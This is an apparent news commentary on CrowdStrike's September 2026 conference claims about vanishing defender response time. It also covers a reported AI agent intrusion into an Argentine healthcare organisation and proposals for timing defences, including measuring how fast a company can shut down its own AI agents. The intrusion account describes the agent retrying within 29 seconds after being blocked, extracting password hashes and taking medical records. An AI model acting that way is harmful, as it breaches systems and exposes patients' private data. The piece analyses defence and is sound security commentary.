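At its September 2026 conference, CrowdStrike questioned whether defenders of computer networks have any time left. Columbus reports that the company's president, Michael Sentonas, said "There's no gap left to measure". Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said that breakout time was over, and that even the record of 27 seconds had been "human speed with better tools". CrowdStrike also launched a product there that controls AI agents automatically, so it had a commercial reason to argue that people are too slow.

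In October, CrowdStrike described an AI agent that broke into an Argentine healthcare organisation. The agent tried another way in 29 seconds after the defences blocked its first attempt, and 17 minutes later it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. A team that needs 71 minutes to detect and react would have been far too late, but an automatic reaction that took ten seconds would have had almost 17 minutes to spare if something had recognised the second attempt.

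Sentonas means a gap that defenders used to get without effort because human attackers were slow. An imposed delay creates a gap deliberately, so its designer needs to time the defenders instead of the attackers. Two of the possible replacements for breakout time that Columbus discusses time the defenders. One times each stage of a response separately, and the other measures how quickly a company can shut down its own AI agents.

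But a network that held every login and file request for four hours would be useless, so this remedy would have been little help against the attacker in Argentina, who took medical records from at least one organisation.
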